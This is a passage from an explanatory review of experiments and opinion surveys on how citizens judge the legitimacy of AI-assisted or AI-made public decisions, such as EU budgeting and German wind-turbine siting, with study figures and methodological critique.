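Starke and Lünich advise EU policymakers to use AI only to assist or inform human decision-makers if they want to maintain current levels of perceived legitimacy. The experiment supports the advice against letting AI decide alone, which lowered ratings on every measure. But letting AI assist also lowered input legitimacy, so even this arrangement may not maintain current levels. It didn't significantly raise any rating either, so the case for hybrid budgeting would have to be that it produces better budgets.

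They also conclude that people will accept AI in policymaking only if there is a "human in the loop", meaning someone who can intervene in the automated process. But the AI-only process already involved humans. Auditors checked the budget and two members of the Commission signed it, which was evidently not enough. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, overlooks these steps when it describes the result as a rejection of "fully autonomous" decision-making. The hybrid process may have done better because humans could change the figures, because some of those humans were elected, or because they debated the budget openly. The experiment did not compare these explanations, which call for different safeguards.

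The advice also depends on what "assist" means in practice. Tretter's warning about leaders who see no alternative suggests that politicians might approve nearly all of an AI system's proposals unchanged. If they do, the hybrid ratings may no longer apply.

Starke and Lünich also warn that people may reject even AI systems that are accurate, fair and transparent. This may be true, but they did not test it, because they told respondents nothing about the system's goals, past accuracy or fairness. People who rejected an unexplained system might accept one with a good record and clear goals.

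The Ombudsman also holds that AI should only assist human decisions. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman asks European Commission about artificial intelligence use in decision making* lists her concerns as accuracy, possible bias, explainability and human oversight. These are reasons to keep humans in charge even if citizens were happy to let an AI system set the budget.

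## Later experiments and opinion surveys

### The wind-power experiment

The closest follow-up to the budget experiment concerns where to build wind turbines. Lünich and colleagues ran it in Germany from 22 July to 3 August 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted European energy supplies. A 2022 German law calls for wind turbines on 2% of the country's land by 2032, up from 0.5%, and researchers were already testing AI systems for finding suitable sites. The scenario was therefore much closer to real policy than an EU budget set by computer, and respondents on average considered it realistic.

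The 1,205 respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. About a third had higher education, compared with 59% in the budget experiment. Everyone first read a short, neutral explanation of AI, then a text about one of two procedures. In the hybrid version, an AI system proposes sites using technical and geographical data and data on local residents and their acceptance of wind power. In the human version, a citizens' council proposes the sites. In both versions, a regional authority has to approve the proposals.

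Half of each group also read a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, that presented energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Some political scientists argue that people accept unusual measures more readily when leaders describe a problem as a security threat. A threat could also have the opposite effect, because people may want an identifiable human to be responsible when the stakes are high. Lünich and colleagues did not predict which would happen.

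The questions on input legitimacy, throughput legitimacy and decision favourability came from the budget experiment. The questions on goal attainment were new and asked, for example, whether the procedure would help guarantee Germany's energy supply. The table combines the groups with and without the security statement.

| Measure (1–5) | Human | Hybrid | Hybrid minus human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
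| Input legitimacy | 3.01 | 2.78 | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) |
| Throughput legitimacy | 3.14 | 3.12 | −0.01 (−0.11 to +0.09) |
| Goal attainment | 3.46 | 3.46 | +0.01 (−0.08 to +0.10) |
| Decision favourability | 3.38 | 3.32 | −0.06 (−0.17 to +0.05) |

As with the EU budget, the hybrid procedure scored lower only on input legitimacy. The standardised effect was almost the same size (.12, compared with .13), even though people felt that citizens had much more of a say this time. They rated the human procedure at 3.01 for input legitimacy, compared with 1.90 for the EU budget. There is therefore no sign that AI drafting would have had a much bigger effect in the budget experiment if scores there had not been so low.

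The larger sample also makes the other three results more informative. Judging by the intervals, the hybrid procedure is unlikely to have lowered throughput legitimacy by more than about 0.11 points or goal attainment by more than 0.08, though a drop of up to 0.17 in favourability remains plausible. The intervals for input and throughput legitimacy do not overlap, which is good evidence that the hybrid procedure lowered input legitimacy more, a difference the budget experiment could not establish.

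The security statement had no detectable effect on the ratings or on the gap between the two procedures. This is weaker evidence, because the war was in the news and even respondents who had not read the statement said national security played a middling role in the decision. The interval for the statement's effect on the input gap is about −0.20 to +0.25, so the statement could have made a moderate difference.

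### Why it is not a clean replication

Starke and Lünich worked on both the budget study and the wind-power study. The wind-power study had no version in which AI decided alone, so it cannot confirm the low ratings such a system received in the budget study.

The citizens' council is a bigger problem. In the human version, ordinary people discuss the sites and choose which to propose, while in the hybrid version residents' views are only data for the AI system. Respondents might have felt just as excluded if human planners had analysed the same data. Lünich and colleagues accept this, and say that the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with ordinary planning procedures, which rarely involve such councils.

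The budget experiment did not have this problem, but its human text reminded readers that voters elect the European Parliament. In both studies, the human text drew more attention to citizens' influence than the hybrid one did. The second result makes it less likely that the first was due to chance, but it does not show that AI caused the drop.

The respondents also saw less difference between the two wind-power procedures than respondents in the budget experiment saw between theirs. They rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the hybrid version and 3.2 in the human one. In the budget experiment, the equivalent ratings of automation were about two points apart, although the question was worded differently. Respondents may therefore have rated the wind-power procedures similarly on throughput legitimacy, goal attainment and favourability partly because the two texts left similar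 impressions.

No independent team appears to have repeated the budget experiment or published a reanalysis of its data.

### Trust in AI and opinions about wind power

Lünich and colleagues also measured trust in AI, trust in politicians and attitudes towards wind power. People who trusted AI more gave higher ratings on all four measures. For throughput legitimacy and favourability, this relationship was stronger in the hybrid group than in the human group (*p* = .032 and .020). If that difference is real, people who trust AI prefer the hybrid procedure and people who distrust it prefer the human one, even though the two groups' average ratings are similar. But neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four measures, which sets the threshold at .0125.

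People who liked wind turbines were more likely to accept a decision to build them, and this opinion mattered far more than who chose the sites. Opinions about wind power had a standardised relationship of .63 with decision favourability, compared with .03 for the type of procedure. Trust in politicians was the strongest predictor of input legitimacy, at .25.

The researchers recommend that governments build public trust in AI if they want people to accept hybrid decisions. However, the study did not change anyone's level of trust, so it cannot show whether raising trust would make people see the decisions as more legitimate.

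### AI compared with human experts

In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) compared an AI system with unelected experts, which the budget experiment did not do. They surveyed 1,602 Germans in March and April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were still scarce. Respondents read that either a computer system or STIKO, the expert commission that advises Germany on vaccination, had drawn up a plan that gave priority to either teachers or prisoners.

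Respondents had already rated how much they favoured early vaccination for different groups, giving teachers 4.31 out of 5 and prisoners 2.09. Putting prisoners first lowered the perceived legitimacy of the decision by 0.66 points. Whether the commission or the computer system decided seems to have made almost no difference, since the model's baseline estimates were 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the computer system. Lünich and Kieslich did not test this difference directly, but it is well within the margin of error.

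They asked the three questions on decision favourability from the budget experiment, plus one on whether respondents recognised the decision. On this measure, support fell when AI replaced politicians in the budget experiment but hardly fell when it replaced experts in the vaccine study. One would expect this difference if people had mainly objected to losing elected control over the budget. However, the comparison is loose, because the vaccine study had no group in which politicians decided, and a choice between teachers and prisoners may provoke such strong feelings that people hardly notice who made it.

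The result is also striking because German vaccination software had publicly failed earlier that year. A system in Bavaria gave younger people in priority groups a random age between 80 and 100 when it ranked them for appointments, so nearly all of them came ahead of people who were actually 80.

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) cites similar evidence from a 2024 study by Haesevoets and colleagues, in which citizens trusted AI systems almost as much as human experts to produce good results. Good results are only one part of legitimacy, though, and neither study included the budget experiment's questions about citizens' influence.

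### Choosing an algorithm and judging its decisions

Unlike the studies described so far, *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) let participants choose the decision-maker, with their own money at stake. Participants first earned money in three tasks that depended on luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them and let them choose whether an algorithm or another person would redistribute the pair's earnings.

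*Ruled by Robots* (2022), the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's summary of the working paper, reports that more than 60% of participants chose the algorithm. The researchers gave the human decision-maker a possible reason to discriminate, to test whether participants chose the algorithm because it has no prejudices, but this did not explain the preference. Once participants saw the results, however, they rated human decisions more favourably.

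People may therefore like the idea of an impartial algorithm more than they like its decisions. Participants in this experiment chose between an algorithm and a stranger with no mandate, so choosing the algorithm did not mean giving up a vote. A majority could choose the algorithm here and still prefer elected politicians to an AI system for setting a budget.

Participants were also satisfied with any division that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they did not share, and reacted badly to divisions that followed none. This may help to explain the poor ratings of the AI-only budget, since the text describing it gave respondents no such principle. An experiment could test this by stating the system's goals in one version of the text and omitting them from another.

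### More trust, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied routine administration in the UK. Each of their 1,198 participants read three short texts, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. Some texts described how officials do the work now. Others described AI doing it and listed the benefits. The rest added one of three drawbacks: the state would come to depend on AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could properly assess how it made them.

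Texts that mentioned only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with the texts about officials. They also increased the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. The researchers had registered a prediction about trust in advance but made none about control.

The questions about control were about whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives, which is close to the idea behind input legitimacy. One of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes quick and good decisions, which is closer to output legitimacy. The loss of control therefore resembles the lower input ratings for the hybrid budget and the wind-power sites. The gain in trust is new. It is the kind of benefit Starke and Lünich predicted for output legitimacy but did not find.

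The likely reason is that Wuttke and colleagues told people what AI would improve. This also makes the gain harder to interpret, because their text about human officials described current practice without promising improvements. A text about officials with better equipment or more staff might have raised trust just as much.

Each drawback reduced trust below its level in the human texts and raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers call this "failure by success" because early gains in efficiency win people over, but wider use later makes them aware of the problems. Their experiment shows how people react when someone points out the drawbacks, but not whether people will discover them through experience or whether good service would outweigh them.

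AI can also help citizens hear one another. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows them alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 participants, using the display raised perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their preferences. The sample was small, and the benefit may come from the stories rather than from AI, since a human interviewer could have collected them. The result is still relevant to the European Commission's plan to summarise public comments with AI, because how the Commission shows people what others have said may matter as much as how well the software summarises it.

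### Different decisions and different people

The purpose of a decision also affects whether people accept AI. In experiments within a national US survey, Raviv found more acceptance of algorithms in decisions designed to assist people (*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, 2025). EU spending mostly fits that description, which suggests that the budget's purpose did not make people especially likely to resist AI.

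Averages can also hide disagreement between political groups. In *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?*, Karpa and Gritsenko asked 2,040 people in Finland to judge automated asylum systems. Their judgements depended strongly on partisan identity, and people reacted sharply against design features that conflicted with their political group's moral expectations. Similarly, supporters of farm subsidies and supporters of research spending might want very different things from a budgeting system, so a small average effect could conceal strong reactions on both sides.

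### Opinion surveys

Surveys usually measure whether people support a use of AI, not whether they consider it legitimate. A person might oppose giving AI a role in parliament but still accept a law that members of parliament wrote with its help.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported AI helping MPs to make better decisions, and how much they supported "AI or robots" making decisions for politicians. On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), the 990 British respondents averaged 2.12 for helping and 1.40 for deciding. Nearly half chose the lowest answer for helping, and almost four in five chose it for deciding. The 2,117 Japanese respondents were less negative, averaging 2.48 for helping and 2.21 for deciding.

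The wording probably widened the gap between the two uses. The first question assumes that AI would improve decisions, while the second mentions robots and no benefit. The averages also exclude people who answered "don't know" or did not complete all the questions, which reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990. The figures may therefore overstate how settled opinion is.

British graduates were 0.29 points more favourable than non-graduates to AI helping MPs. They were 0.16 points less favourable to AI making the decisions, once general attitudes towards AI were controlled for. If highly educated Germans think similarly, the budget experiment may have overstated the general population's difference in views between hybrid and AI-only decision-making, because its volunteers were well educated.

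Pickering and colleagues (2026) found that people in both countries were fairly open to AI handling routine administrative tasks, but less so when the decisions were complex or required discretion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a survey of 142 countries, published in 2020, that found large regional differences in trust in AI decision-making.

König used a representative online panel in Germany to study support for AI in public administration, in assisting political decisions and in replacing political decision-makers. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary, people who favoured liberal or participatory democracy were more sceptical of AI in politics, especially at higher levels of authority, while people who judged democracy mainly by its results were more supportive. This fits the experiments, in which AI most consistently weakened people's sense of having a say.

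In the 2019 poll that Starke and Lünich cited, 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2023 survey by CAIS, a German research centre, about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. The polls covered different populations and asked different questions, so they do not show that support fell.

### Why surveys look more negative than experiments

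In both surveys and experiments, people prefer AI that helps politicians to AI that replaces them. The results seem to differ on how much people mind the help. Support for it was low in the British survey, but in both German experiments people rated hybrid procedures about as highly as human ones on everything except input legitimacy.

Lünich and colleagues suggest that people are wary of AI in politics as an abstract idea but more pragmatic about a specific use, such as finding sites for wind turbines. A text also gives details that a one-line survey question leaves out, including who has the final say. Without those details, some survey respondents may imagine MPs doing whatever a chatbot tells them.

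The two methods also differ in that an experiment compares AI with a human alternative, while survey respondents typically rate AI alone. A low survey score for AI assistance could therefore partly reflect a low opinion of politicians. Trust in government averaged only 2.85 out of 7 among the British respondents, and those who trusted it less were also less willing to let MPs use AI. Also asking respondents how much they supported MPs making decisions without AI would have shown how much of the opposition was to AI and how much was to the MPs.
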